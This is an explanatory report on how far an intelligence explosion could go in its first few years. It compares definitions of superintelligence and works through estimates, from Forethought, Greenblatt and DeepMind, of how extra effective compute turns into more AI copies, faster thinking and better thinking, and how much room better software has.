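# How far an intelligence explosion could go in the near term, and what would stop it

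## The first superintelligence and the near-term limit

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the research behind their successors that AI progress becomes much faster than before. Recursive self-improvement would drive it, with AI systems helping to produce more capable systems that then contribute more to the next round of research. People have argued since the 1960s about whether this could happen. A separate question is how far it would get in its first few years, before it ran short of better algorithms, chips, electricity, data or time.

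People discussing the outcome of an intelligence explosion tend to use "superintelligence" for a very wide range of AIs. The least capable is minimal superintelligence, an AI that only just exceeds the best humans (or, on a stricter definition, large groups of experts) at nearly all cognitive tasks. The near-term limit is somewhere above that. It is the highest capability that AI could reach within a few years of automating AI research, using the chips, factories, energy and data that already exist or could be produced in that time.

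The distinction between these two levels matters in practice. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a Second Thoughts blog post, argues that people must learn to manage systems smarter than themselves by the time AI first becomes modestly smarter than people, and predicts that much of the critical safety work will happen in the period just after that. That period will be long if the near-term limit is only a little higher or takes years to reach, but very short if AI advances far beyond the first level within months.

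### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated to 1965 by later writers) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many who quote him leave out that condition.

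Part of Good's argument is implicit, and the philosopher Toby Ord spells it out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI. The design process has to repeat. A first system builds a second that is better at AI research, the second builds a third, and so on. For the chain to run away, each system must be better than the last at building successors, and the gains must not shrink so quickly that the chain peters out. Good's reasoning doesn't establish how large each step is, how long it takes or where the steps end, and the distance between minimal superintelligence and the near-term limit depends on all three.

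Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly. It applies whether people still do almost all of the work or AI does all of it, and whether an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system. It also includes loops that only speed up progress by some multiple and loops whose gains soon run out. This breadth is useful because it means the loop already exists in a weak form, so the discussion can focus on how strong it could become.

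### Where superintelligence begins

Good's machine stands far above every human before his argument even starts. Later definitions put the bar in other places.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind range from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with other people. The intellect could run on any substrate, such as a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The definition excludes organisations such as companies and the scientific community. Bostrom granted that these can perform tasks no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

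*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a much higher bar. It reserves the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must exceed large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. AlphaGo doesn't qualify, because it plays Go better than any human but does nothing else. The paper's example of a collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. An ASI has to beat such groups reliably, in about a tenth of the time or less. With 30,000 experts, for example, that means outdoing 300,000 person-years of skilled work within one year.

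The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. The cut-off date is needed because human ability rises as tools improve, and without one a group of people could meet any challenge by first building an ASI and then handing it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered, but set aside, a different test, on which an AI is superintelligent once it performs virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of humans. That bar would probably be higher still, since people who use AI may keep improving on what the AI can do alone for a long time.

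Definitions differ on where superintelligence begins. An AI slightly better than the best living experts in nearly every field, from mathematics to negotiation, would be what Second Thoughts calls intermediate superintelligence, which it defines as AI that modestly exceeds human capability across almost all economically meaningful tasks. The same AI arguably falls just short of Bostrom's definition, which requires it to be "much smarter" than humans. Genewein and colleagues would place a single copy of it in the wide space between AGI and ASI. They don't name this intermediate level, but they acknowledge that even a system that only matches experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence.

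Copies complicate the comparison. Genewein and colleagues allow one ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. The same model might then fail their test as a single copy but pass it as a million well-organised copies, in which case part of the gap between the two bars depends on how many chips are available. Bostrom excludes companies, so a million expert-level AIs organised like a company might outperform a research field and still not be what he had in mind. A system that clears the higher bar therefore might not clear the lower one.

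Superintelligence has no standard definition, and some popular definitions are too loose to establish how capable a system must be to qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, for instance, describes superintelligence as a system that "far surpasses our cognitive abilities", without stating whose abilities or by how much. A forecast that superintelligence will arrive in a given year can therefore mean very different things. In this report, minimal superintelligence ordinarily means a system just above the best individuals in ability, though under DeepMind's stricter definition it means one just above large groups of experts.

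### The near-term limit and the ceilings above it

The near-term limit is a working definition and isn't an established term in the literature. It applies to a window of a few years, starting when AI can do all of AI research. The length of the window is arbitrary, and a longer one would allow time to build more chip factories and power stations. The window is there to exclude answers that depend on what a civilisation could build in a century.

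Two other ceilings are easy to confuse with it. The effective limit of software is the level beyond which better algorithms and data could no longer extract more capability from fixed hardware. It has no clock. The best possible algorithms might exist in principle and still take decades to find, even for AI researchers, and then the near-term limit would lie well below what the hardware could support. The limits of physics are further off again: the least energy that a computation can use, and the total energy there is to use. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) follows this as far as capturing all the energy that the sun emits, which nobody expects within a few years. (Mathematics has an endpoint of its own in AIXI, an ideal agent that no real computer can run.)

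The near-term limit can differ from the software limit because hardware can grow during the window. AI at the end of the few years might well surpass what perfect software could have done on the chips available at the start, but it cannot surpass what perfect software could do on the chips available by then.

### A unit for the distance

There is no agreed unit for measuring how far apart two levels of intelligence are. Ord points out that researchers disagree about what intelligence is, and so about what to measure, and that even if they could agree on a ranking of all AI systems, they would still have to decide what numbers to assign to it. The choice of scale can determine whether progress looks steady or explosive. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the usual rating. But Elo is the logarithm of an underlying strength that sets the odds of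 winning, and on that scale the same programs have improved exponentially.

Many estimates of an intelligence explosion avoid the problem by counting effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. Later it has enough chips to use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and its researchers have found algorithms that reach the same performance with a third of the computation. The new training run has 4 × 3 = 12 times the effective compute of the old one, so matching it with the old algorithms would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

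Because these factors multiply into large numbers, it is easier to count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten. If hardware grows 100-fold (2 OOMs) and software becomes 10,000 times more efficient (4 OOMs), effective compute grows a million-fold (6 OOMs).

Genewein and colleagues estimate the recent pace in just this way:

- Better chips have given about 1.5 times more computation per dollar each year.
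- Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year.
- Better algorithms have contributed about a factor of 3 a year.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10, or one OOM a year. They call this conservative and stress that each factor is uncertain. For example, one recent estimate they cite puts the algorithmic factor at about 6 a year, which would double the product to 22.5, or about 1.35 OOMs a year. Over ten years, that difference of about a third of an OOM a year compounds to a factor of more than a thousand.

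Effective compute measures what goes into an AI system, so six more OOMs do not make an AI a million times more intelligent, and it is unclear what that would mean. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability grows in proportion to effective compute or whether each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute again. Six OOMs would increase capability far more in the first case than in the second.

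### Three feedback loops

Effective compute can rise through better software, better chips or more chips. AI could speed up each of these, so Forethought distinguishes three feedback loops.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves training algorithms, data and the ways of using a trained model | About three months to train a new leading model; less for improvements made after training |
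| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better processes for making them | Many months to bring the technology into factories and produce a stock of chips |
| Chip production | Builds and runs more chip factories, with the help of robots | Years to build a factory |

Forethought expects AI to take over the software work first. That work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can generate their own training data for it and observe their own staff doing it. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, and the experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production comes last because it requires advanced robotics, an area where AI progress is slow, across the whole supply chain from mining to running the factories.

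Delays limit how many times a feedback loop can compound in the near term. In three years, a loop with a three-month delay can complete at most twelve rounds, while one that requires new factories may complete only one. These delays could shrink as AI improves the methods of training and construction, but on present figures the software loop can compound the most times in that period.

The loops can also run together. Forethought calls the result a software intelligence explosion if the first loop is enough by itself, an AI-technology explosion if progress also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion if it needs all three loops. So even if the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion by itself, one could still happen later with help from chips and factories, though it might come too late to raise the near-term limit by much.

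### When an explosion could start

The software loop closes fully when it no longer needs human researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls systems at that point ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". Forethought defines full automation as AI being able to replace each human researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AIs that each think 30 times faster. That is 900 times as much thinking, so a company with 1,000 researchers would have the research labour of 900,000. This does not mean progress would be 900 times faster, because the company would not have 900 times as many chips to test the resulting ideas.

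In late 2026 the world is well short of this, and Genewein and colleagues write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". AI systems help write the code of new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Ord counts these as minor examples of partial automation.

Under Forethought's definition, "equally able" AIs have to match human researchers at AI research, but they need no special talent for medicine, law or persuasion. An explosion could therefore begin with systems that don't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, let alone DeepMind's.

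An intelligence explosion could also begin later, or not at all. AI might slightly surpass the best humans in nearly every field and still speed up its own development only moderately, because research also needs training runs, data and a lot of routine work. Second Thoughts leaned towards this view when GPT-4 was a current model, and expected the intermediate period to last for years, if not decades.

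An intelligence explosion could start before or after AI reaches minimal superintelligence, and the order affects how long AI stays near that level. If the explosion starts first, AI will already be improving quickly when it reaches minimal superintelligence and may stay near that level only briefly. If minimal superintelligence comes first, it could remain the best AI in existence for years.

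## What more effective compute buys: more copies, faster thinking, better thinking

Estimates of how far an intelligence explosion would go are usually in orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. An AI company can use an extra OOM in three main ways: to run more copies of an AI, run each copy faster, or train an AI that thinks better. The number of copies and their speed are fairly easy to measure. Better thinking probably matters most for the gap between minimal superintelligence and the near-term limit, but there is little evidence about it.

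### Copies, speed and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named each form. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence was narrower because it excluded collectives.

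Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that digital minds have over biological ones and that grow with compute. Most concern copies and speed. A company can duplicate an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause, restore or multiply the copies. The copies can share raw experience, so each can learn from thousands of others. An AI can also move to a better computer. More compute makes it think faster, and today's language models already take in several books in seconds. The advantage closest to better thinking is working memory, since an AI can hold far more in mind at once than a person can.

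Some of these advantages might make thinking worse. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence that people form deep models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine without that limit might not need such models and so might not develop them. Training on human data seems to give AI some of them anyway, though it's unclear whether that is enough.

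Faster thinking speeds up research more than extra copies do. Many researchers working at once duplicate each other's efforts, whereas one very fast researcher can use each result before choosing the next step. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a simple model of AI research in which 30 times as many researchers speed up software progress by a factor of about 2.8, while researchers who each think 30 times faster speed it up by a factor of about 5.5. Both factors are far below 30, partly because the model holds the chips for experiments fixed.

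Better thinking may be worth even more. If researchers double the efficiency of training, they can train a model with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this would help research as much as doubling the number of copies about 1.7 times, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5 times. The paper uses 2, which would make this gain in quality as useful as having four times as many copies. Second Thoughts offers the intuition that a million Einsteins on one project would achieve more than one Einstein, but would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experiments to finish.

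### A million-fold gain, worked through

The conversion that Forethought uses comes from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), a blog post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. His median guess is that better software would add about 6 OOMs of effective compute in the first year after full automation of AI research, if the company went as fast as it could. He then guesses what each OOM would buy, all at the same time:

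- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals

A software engineer who goes from 1,000th best in the world to 100th best has improved tenfold in rank. We can extend this scale to an AI that is already better than everyone by imagining a larger population to compare it with. Another tenfold improvement would make it the best software engineer across ten Earths.

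Over six OOMs of effective compute, the number of copies grows by a factor of 3⁶ = 729, which Greenblatt rounds up to 1,000. Speed grows by a factor of 1.25⁶, or about 4. Rank improves by a factor of 20⁶ = 64 million, or nearly 8 OOMs.

He starts from 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. He gets the 50 by multiplying four guesses: 3 for working around the clock, 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for switching to a cheaper and faster model when the work allows it. The result is 60, which he rounds down. After effective compute grows by six orders of magnitude, there are 20 million copies at 200 times human speed, and the total amount of thinking has grown from that of a million people to that of four billion.

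Forethought begins with 30,000 expert-level AIs at 30 times human speed and ends with 30 million at 120 times. Multiplying copies by speed gives totals of 900,000 and 3.6 billion, which are close to Greenblatt's. Forethought estimates that each of the later AIs would surpass the top human expert in ability by about three times as much as the top expert surpasses a median one.

A company could put more of the gain into quality and less into copies. Greenblatt chose his split to give an intuition and doesn't claim it's the best one. But he expects real companies to end up with more copies as well as smarter ones, because some work benefits from many cheap workers. To fit several generations of AI into one year, a company also has to keep its training runs short, which favours smaller and faster models.

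### Where the estimate of quality comes from

Greenblatt thinks that rank understates how far AI could surpass people, and he prefers to measure the gap in standard deviations (SDs), the usual unit of variation within a group. He estimates a gain of 1.2 SDs per OOM, using the spread of ability within a profession. For a profession of two million people whose ability follows a bell curve, SDs correspond to ranks roughly as follows.

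| SDs above the median | Position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000th |
| 2 | 50,000th |
| 3 | 2,700th |
| 4 | 63rd |
| 5 | Just above the best person |
| 6 | Best of 500 Earths |
| 7 | Best of 400,000 Earths |

Six OOMs of effective compute add 7.2 SDs of ability. The AIs start slightly below the best humans, so they end about 6 SDs above them, or 11 above the median human. Greenblatt guesses that human ability reaches its limit around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, in which case no human population, however large, would include someone as capable as these AIs.

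He bases his case for SDs over rank on Go. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10²⁵ FLOP would have 3 to 8 OOMs more effective compute than programs needed to start beating the best human. He thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, which is a bigger lead than the rank model predicts. He expects rank to be more accurate near the top of the human range, since AI has historically taken a long time to pass through it.

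The figure of 1.2 comes from several comparisons that disagree with each other:

- **Exams.** GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5. It scored higher by 0.5 SDs of human test-takers on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus. That is around 1 SD per OOM.
- **Reasoning models.** OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each did about 1 SD better than the one before in competitive programming and on a mathematics competition. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar step between the first two plausible.
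- **Brains.** One SD of human brain size is about 12% in volume and goes with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A brain would have to grow by 12% about 20 times over to become ten times larger, which gives 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs per OOM. The estimate falls to 3 if tenfold training compute only makes an AI about three times larger, with the rest going on data.
- **Go.** In one training run, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from the level of roughly the 1,000th-best human to above the best between hours 15 and 40. That is 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or close to 4 SDs per OOM. A later version with a larger network needed more compute to cover the same ground.

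Greenblatt gives most weight to the evidence from language models and estimates a little above 1 SD per OOM, "with huge error bars". Over six OOMs, the AIs gain 6 SDs at 1 SD per OOM but 36 at the brain-based rate. The exam results also come from models that were still within the human range, and nobody has checked that the same rate holds several SDs above that range.

Forethought's "three times" depends on who counts as a median expert. In a profession of two million, the best person is 5 SDs above the median, so a lead of 6 SDs is 1.2 times that gap. The staff of a leading AI company are more select. Greenblatt suggests that their median might be at 1.5 SDs and their best few researchers at 4.5, so the gap would be 3 SDs and the same lead would be twice the gap.

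His second method doesn't use effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years, at the ordinary pace of progress, to go from the level of the median employee to that of the best few. If the first year after full automation brings another five years' worth of progress, AI will cover 2.5 more gaps of that size. (Forethought counts a million-fold gain as six years, which would make it three.) The result depends heavily on how fast progress was before full automation. If AI crossed the first gap in one year because progress was already three times faster than normal, that gap represents three years of ordinary progress, and five more years cover only 1.7 gaps. Nobody can use this method with real figures until AI has crossed that first gap.

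In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made an earlier, looser comparison. He argued that automated research could add five or more OOMs within a year, and compared this to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he likened to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He then imagined another step of that size starting from expert-level AI. The analogy illustrates that five OOMs made a large difference in the past, but it is weak evidence about the future because it holds only if five OOMs add as much capability at the top of the human range as they did at the bottom.

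### If ability grows with the logarithm of compute

Greenblatt's SDs and Aschenbrenner's analogy both rest on the assumption that ability grows with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. A million-fold increase is then six equal steps, and exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in ability.

The main support comes from how language models improve as they get bigger. Developers track a model's test loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as the reciprocal of this loss and reports that accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of compute. Doubling accuracy, and so halving the loss, therefore takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute, or six OOMs. This is a power law, not a logarithm, but the exponent is so small that each OOM raises accuracy by only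 about 12%, and the two are hard to tell apart over a few OOMs.

Test scores are another argument for measuring AI capability by the logarithm of compute, though a weaker one than it seems. The share of a benchmark's tasks that AI can solve tends to follow a symmetrical S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and some IQ tests use the same kind of curve to put questions and people on one scale. But people who design benchmarks pick tasks that current AI can partly solve, and no score can go above 100%, so an S-curve might appear however fast AI was improving.

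The logarithmic view makes some popular images of superintelligence look implausible in the near term. IQ tests set one SD at 15 points, so Greenblatt's rate would give 18 points per OOM, or 108 points for six. This conversion is rough because he measures SDs within professions, not across the whole population. Going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 is a gain of 60 SDs, which would take 50 OOMs at his rate, far more than the 6 to 16 that Forethought thinks better software could add after full automation. At the brain-based rate of 6 SDs per OOM, it would take only 10 OOMs. It also isn't clear what an IQ of 1,000 would mean, because the scale comes from comparing people with each other.

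The returns look much better on other measures. A common one is the length of tasks an AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a blog post, gives a rough rule in its title. If the rule held for six OOMs of training compute, task length would grow by 5⁶, or about 15,600 times, which would take an AI from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a person nearly eight years of full-time work. Genewein and colleagues also note that progress on many benchmarks has accelerated in recent years.

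Even if the logarithmic view is right, it applies only to the quality of thinking. The company would still have a thousand times more copies, each thinking four times faster. A modest lead in ability can also produce a large lead in results. The best research scientist at an AI company gets far more out of the same chips than the median one, so in that field the returns to ability are still large at the top of the human range. Greenblatt thinks these returns may continue beyond that range, but finds it plausible that they drop off sharply a little above it.

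### Whether it is only better equipment

Some critics think "superintelligence" is a misleading word for these gains. Its proponents say AI would be so capable because of speed, memory, copying and shared knowledge, which the critics regard as better equipment for the kind of thinking people already do. The critics also argue that any expert can explain a result to a motivated learner who has enough time. On this view, an answer that nobody could ever follow would be noise rather than a higher form of insight.

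They are right in the sense that a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, including a superintelligent one, so no AI could think a thought that is strictly beyond people. But the same is true of a pocket calculator or a weather model, and it has no bearing on what people can do in a lifetime. It also doesn't change the size of the gap, because four billion AI workers who differ from the best humans only in their equipment would still do most of the world's thinking.

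Extra equipment often can't make up for worse thinking. Go is the clearest case, if Greenblatt is right that even the best human player from a billion Earths would lose to a program that researchers could train today.

Second Thoughts suggests why small differences in ability can matter so much. People break a complex task into subtasks, and those into smaller ones. If a weaker programmer's plan has twice as many steps, and each step takes twice as long, the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many more layers, and the losses multiply at each one. At some point the weaker programmer can't finish at all. Second Thoughts gives GPT-3 as another example of this pattern, because it easily did things that GPT-2 couldn't do.

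An old puzzle in the same post shows the problem with judging a mind by what it can explain. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour, while a fly goes back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. One can find the distance the fly covers by adding up an infinite series of ever shorter trips, or by noticing that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly must have covered 15 miles. Anyone can follow the short solution after hearing it, even if they wouldn't have found it themselves. A superintelligence could be far better than people at finding such solutions and still explain every one.

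How far this goes outside games is unknown. Second Thoughts raised the possibility that on complex, open-ended problems the number of options grows so fast that each further step in ability becomes much harder, and that people are already near the point where this happens. The paper concluded that it was then too soon to tell. Wins at Go don't settle the question, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner.

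### Why the shape of progress depends on the measure

The dispute over the logarithm is partly about units, and chess ratings show why. Elo is logarithmic, so a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. If a program gains 400 points every decade, it is equally correct to say that its Elo rises at a constant rate or that its underlying strength grows tenfold per decade.

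Ord states the general version. Let *A* be some measure of ability and *B* = log *A*. If *A* grows exponentially, so that d*A*/d*t* = *kA*, then d*B*/d*t* = *k*, and *B* grows linearly. If *A* grows doubly exponentially, *B* grows exponentially.

A singularity, the mathematical term for growth to infinity by a fixed date, would still appear after the change of scale. If *A* went to infinity by some date, its logarithm would too, just more slowly. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does as well. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, so does the other, even if they differ in every other way.

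Many useful measures aren't similar in this sense. Engineers often rate a machine by its mean time between failures. An AI that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once in 1,000. At 100% it never fails, so the mean time between failures is infinite. A plot of that number would shoot up to infinity, while a plot of the percentage of correct answers would rise by only its last fraction of a point. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the first equations also had a singularity. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came from their choice of coordinates and not from anything in nature.

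The best-known measure of general AI progress has a similar weakness. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Ord points out that the time horizon could become infinite if an AI were perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR tests, whatever the task's length. Such an AI might still be bad at learning on the job, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Another AI could be much more capable than it even at the tested skills, by solving harder problems with less compute.

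The same caution applies to effective compute, the unit behind most estimates of the gap. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Where no such check exists, performance may level off however much compute a company has. Ord concludes that even unlimited effective compute would not necessarily make an AI better than people in every area. Six more OOMs might make AI far better at mathematics than any mathematician without producing minimal superintelligence, which requires exceeding the best humans at nearly everything.

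## How much better software could get on the same hardware

Better software can add six OOMs of effective compute only if it has that much room to improve. There must be a limit, since no algorithm could make a pocket calculator perform as well as a top human expert. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that software will be 6 to 16 OOMs below its effective limit when AI research is fully automated. The low end would leave just enough room for Greenblatt's million-fold gain.

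Their estimate is about training efficiency, meaning how much capability a company gets from a given amount of training compute. They compare AI training with human learning, then guess how far a training method could surpass human learning. They say that much of this is guesswork.

### From AI training to human learning

People seem to learn with far less computation than AI does. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years. They assume that the first AI that can do all AI research will take 10²⁸ FLOP to train, and that it will then get as much done per unit of compute as a human expert does. Its training would therefore be 10,000 times (4 OOMs) less efficient than human learning. They call this a "very toy calculation" and widen the result to 2–6 OOMs because both figures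 are very uncertain.

The more compute a company needs to train the first system that reaches full automation, the more room is left for better software, because a company that needs less compute has already found much of the available efficiency. If the training run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap to human learning is 2 orders of magnitude, and if it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, the gap is 6.

The comparison counts only one lifetime and leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain before birth. This omission may matter less than it seems, because evolution can only pass on what fits in the genome, which holds about a billion bits, and an AI company would need to find an equally good starting point just once to use it in every later training run. Even so, the brain shows only that such efficient learning is possible, not that anyone could find the method within a few years.

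### Beyond human learning

Human learning efficiency isn't the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list three ways to improve the data a brain learns from and four ways to improve on the brain itself. For each, they guess a range for how many times more efficient it could make learning.

| Improvement | Low | High | Why there is room |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 | 100,000 | A brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years |
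| More relevant data | 3 | 10 | An AI researcher spends at most 8 hours a day on relevant learning, and often much less |
| Better data | 3 | 300 | Most material is much worse than an outstanding teacher could prepare, and AI could add examples of superhuman work |
| No biological constraints | 3 | 100 | Signals in the brain are slow, each synapse learns only from nearby ones, and the brain can't use the same weights in several places |
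| The best of human variation | 3 | 10 | Combining all the best mutations might add more than 100 IQ points |
| Better learning rules | 3 | 30 | Evolution is a blind search, and the genome limits how complicated the brain's algorithm can be |
| Better coordination | 3 | 10 | People coordinate through language, but copies of an AI could share their internal states |
| **All seven multiplied** | **7,290** | **9 × 10¹³** | |

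The low ends multiply to 10 × 3⁶ = 7,290, or just under 4 OOMs. The high ends multiply to almost 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and suspected they had counted some gains twice, so they cut it to 10. Adding the 2–6 OOMs between AI training and human learning gives the final range of 6–16 OOMs.

The first row accounts for 4 of the 10 OOMs between the low and high totals, far more than any other row. Data quality accounts for another 2. Without the first row, the range would be about 3 to 9 OOMs before any cut. The other six rows all have a low end of 3x, which looks like a rough guess that there is probably some gain rather than a measurement.

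Six months earlier, a Forethought research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), had given a higher estimate, that software could add about 13 OOMs. It started from a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that GPT-6 would be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2. At that size, AI training would be 5 OOMs less efficient than human learning. Adding 4–12 OOMs for improvements beyond human learning gave a total of 9–17, with a midpoint of 13.

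The midpoint of the later range is 11. Half the difference comes from the smaller training run, and half from lowering the top of the second range from 12 to 10. Since the two estimates share a method and most of their guesses, their rough agreement doesn't make either more credible.

### More capability, or the same capability for less

A company can use better training methods to get a more capable model from the same compute, or to train an equally capable model with less. Davidson and Houlden's 6–16 OOMs refer to the first use. The second would reach a limit much sooner. If software could cut the compute needed for a given capability by 16 OOMs, a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would shrink to 10¹² FLOP, which a modern phone can do in about a second. It isn't plausible that so little compute could train a model to do AI research.

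In the other direction, 16 OOMs mean that 10²⁸ FLOP with the best possible software would achieve as much as 10⁴⁴ FLOP with the original software. This is more plausible but much harder to check, because nobody will ever do a training run of 10⁴⁴ FLOP for comparison.

Image recognition shows how different the two numbers can be. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. They argued that this probably understated progress, because researchers had also made new capabilities possible that might have taken an astronomical amount of compute to reach with the old methods. But they added that an estimate of that amount might not mean much.

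The same caution applies to the 16 OOMs. Suppose that beyond some point, extra compute barely improves the original software. A new algorithm that does slightly better could then count as a gain of any number of OOMs, because no amount of compute would make the old one match it. The previous section's rates for converting OOMs into ability assume that the old software would have kept improving with compute as it had before. If it wouldn't have, 16 OOMs might add much less ability than those rates suggest.

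### Whether the brain is short of data

The first row of the table, which has the widest range, depends on a rule for language models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind worked out how best to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. Their rule, called Chinchilla after the model they trained with it, is to use about 20 tokens (fragments of text) for each parameter (an adjustable number in the network). If a synapse is like a parameter and a second of life is like a token, the brain gets only one token for every 100,000 parameters.

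The Chinchilla researchers fitted this formula for a model's loss *L*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

For a brain with *N* = 10¹⁴ and *D* = 10⁹, the middle term is 0.007 and the last is 1.24, so almost all of the avoidable loss comes from having too little data. A model with about 260 million parameters, trained on 8 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with the least compute. Training it would take roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, between 4 and 5 OOMs less than the brain uses. Davidson and Houlden report 4.5 OOMs from a similar calculation.

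This result is hard to take literally. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and most of its training text was in a collection of about 9 billion tokens (Patel and Han, 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*). So the Chinchilla formula implies that a model smaller than GPT-2, trained on about as much data, would match a human brain. People clearly learn much more from each data point than GPT-2 did, and a formula fitted to language models doesn't capture that.

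The answer also depends heavily on what counts as a data point. A second of seeing and hearing could easily contain more than one word's worth of information. At ten data points a second, the same formula gives a saving of about 3 OOMs instead of almost 5. At a hundred the saving is about 1 OOM, and at a thousand there is none.

Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that a completely different rule might apply to the brain. They also make the simpler argument that animals don't live long enough to learn for thousands of years, so biology may have kept brains from getting the best amount of data. This is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect a gain of 100,000 rather than 10. If the gain is 10 at both ends of the range, the top falls from 14 to 10 OOMs before any correction for double counting.

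### Whether the gains multiply

Multiplying the seven ranges assumes that each improvement is worth just as much after a company has made the others, but some of the improvements overlap. For instance, giving a learner thousands of years of well-chosen lessons would fix the shortage of data, the low share of relevant data and the poor quality of data at once.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from real AI systems about how much this matters. It reports the gains from several improvements to language models, measured separately and then together. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the combined gain was only 7.9, which is about two-thirds as many OOMs. If the seven improvements on human learning overlapped to the same degree, the high end would fall from 14 OOMs to 9.4, close to the 10 that Davidson and Houlden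 chose. The low end would also fall, from almost 4 OOMs to about 2.6, but Davidson and Houlden did not lower it.

The seven guesses are also unlikely to all turn out at the same end of their ranges. If they were independent, and each equally likely to be anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, their product would have a 90% chance of being between about 6.5 and 11 OOMs. But they may not be independent, because the same people made them and could be too optimistic or too pessimistic about all of them.

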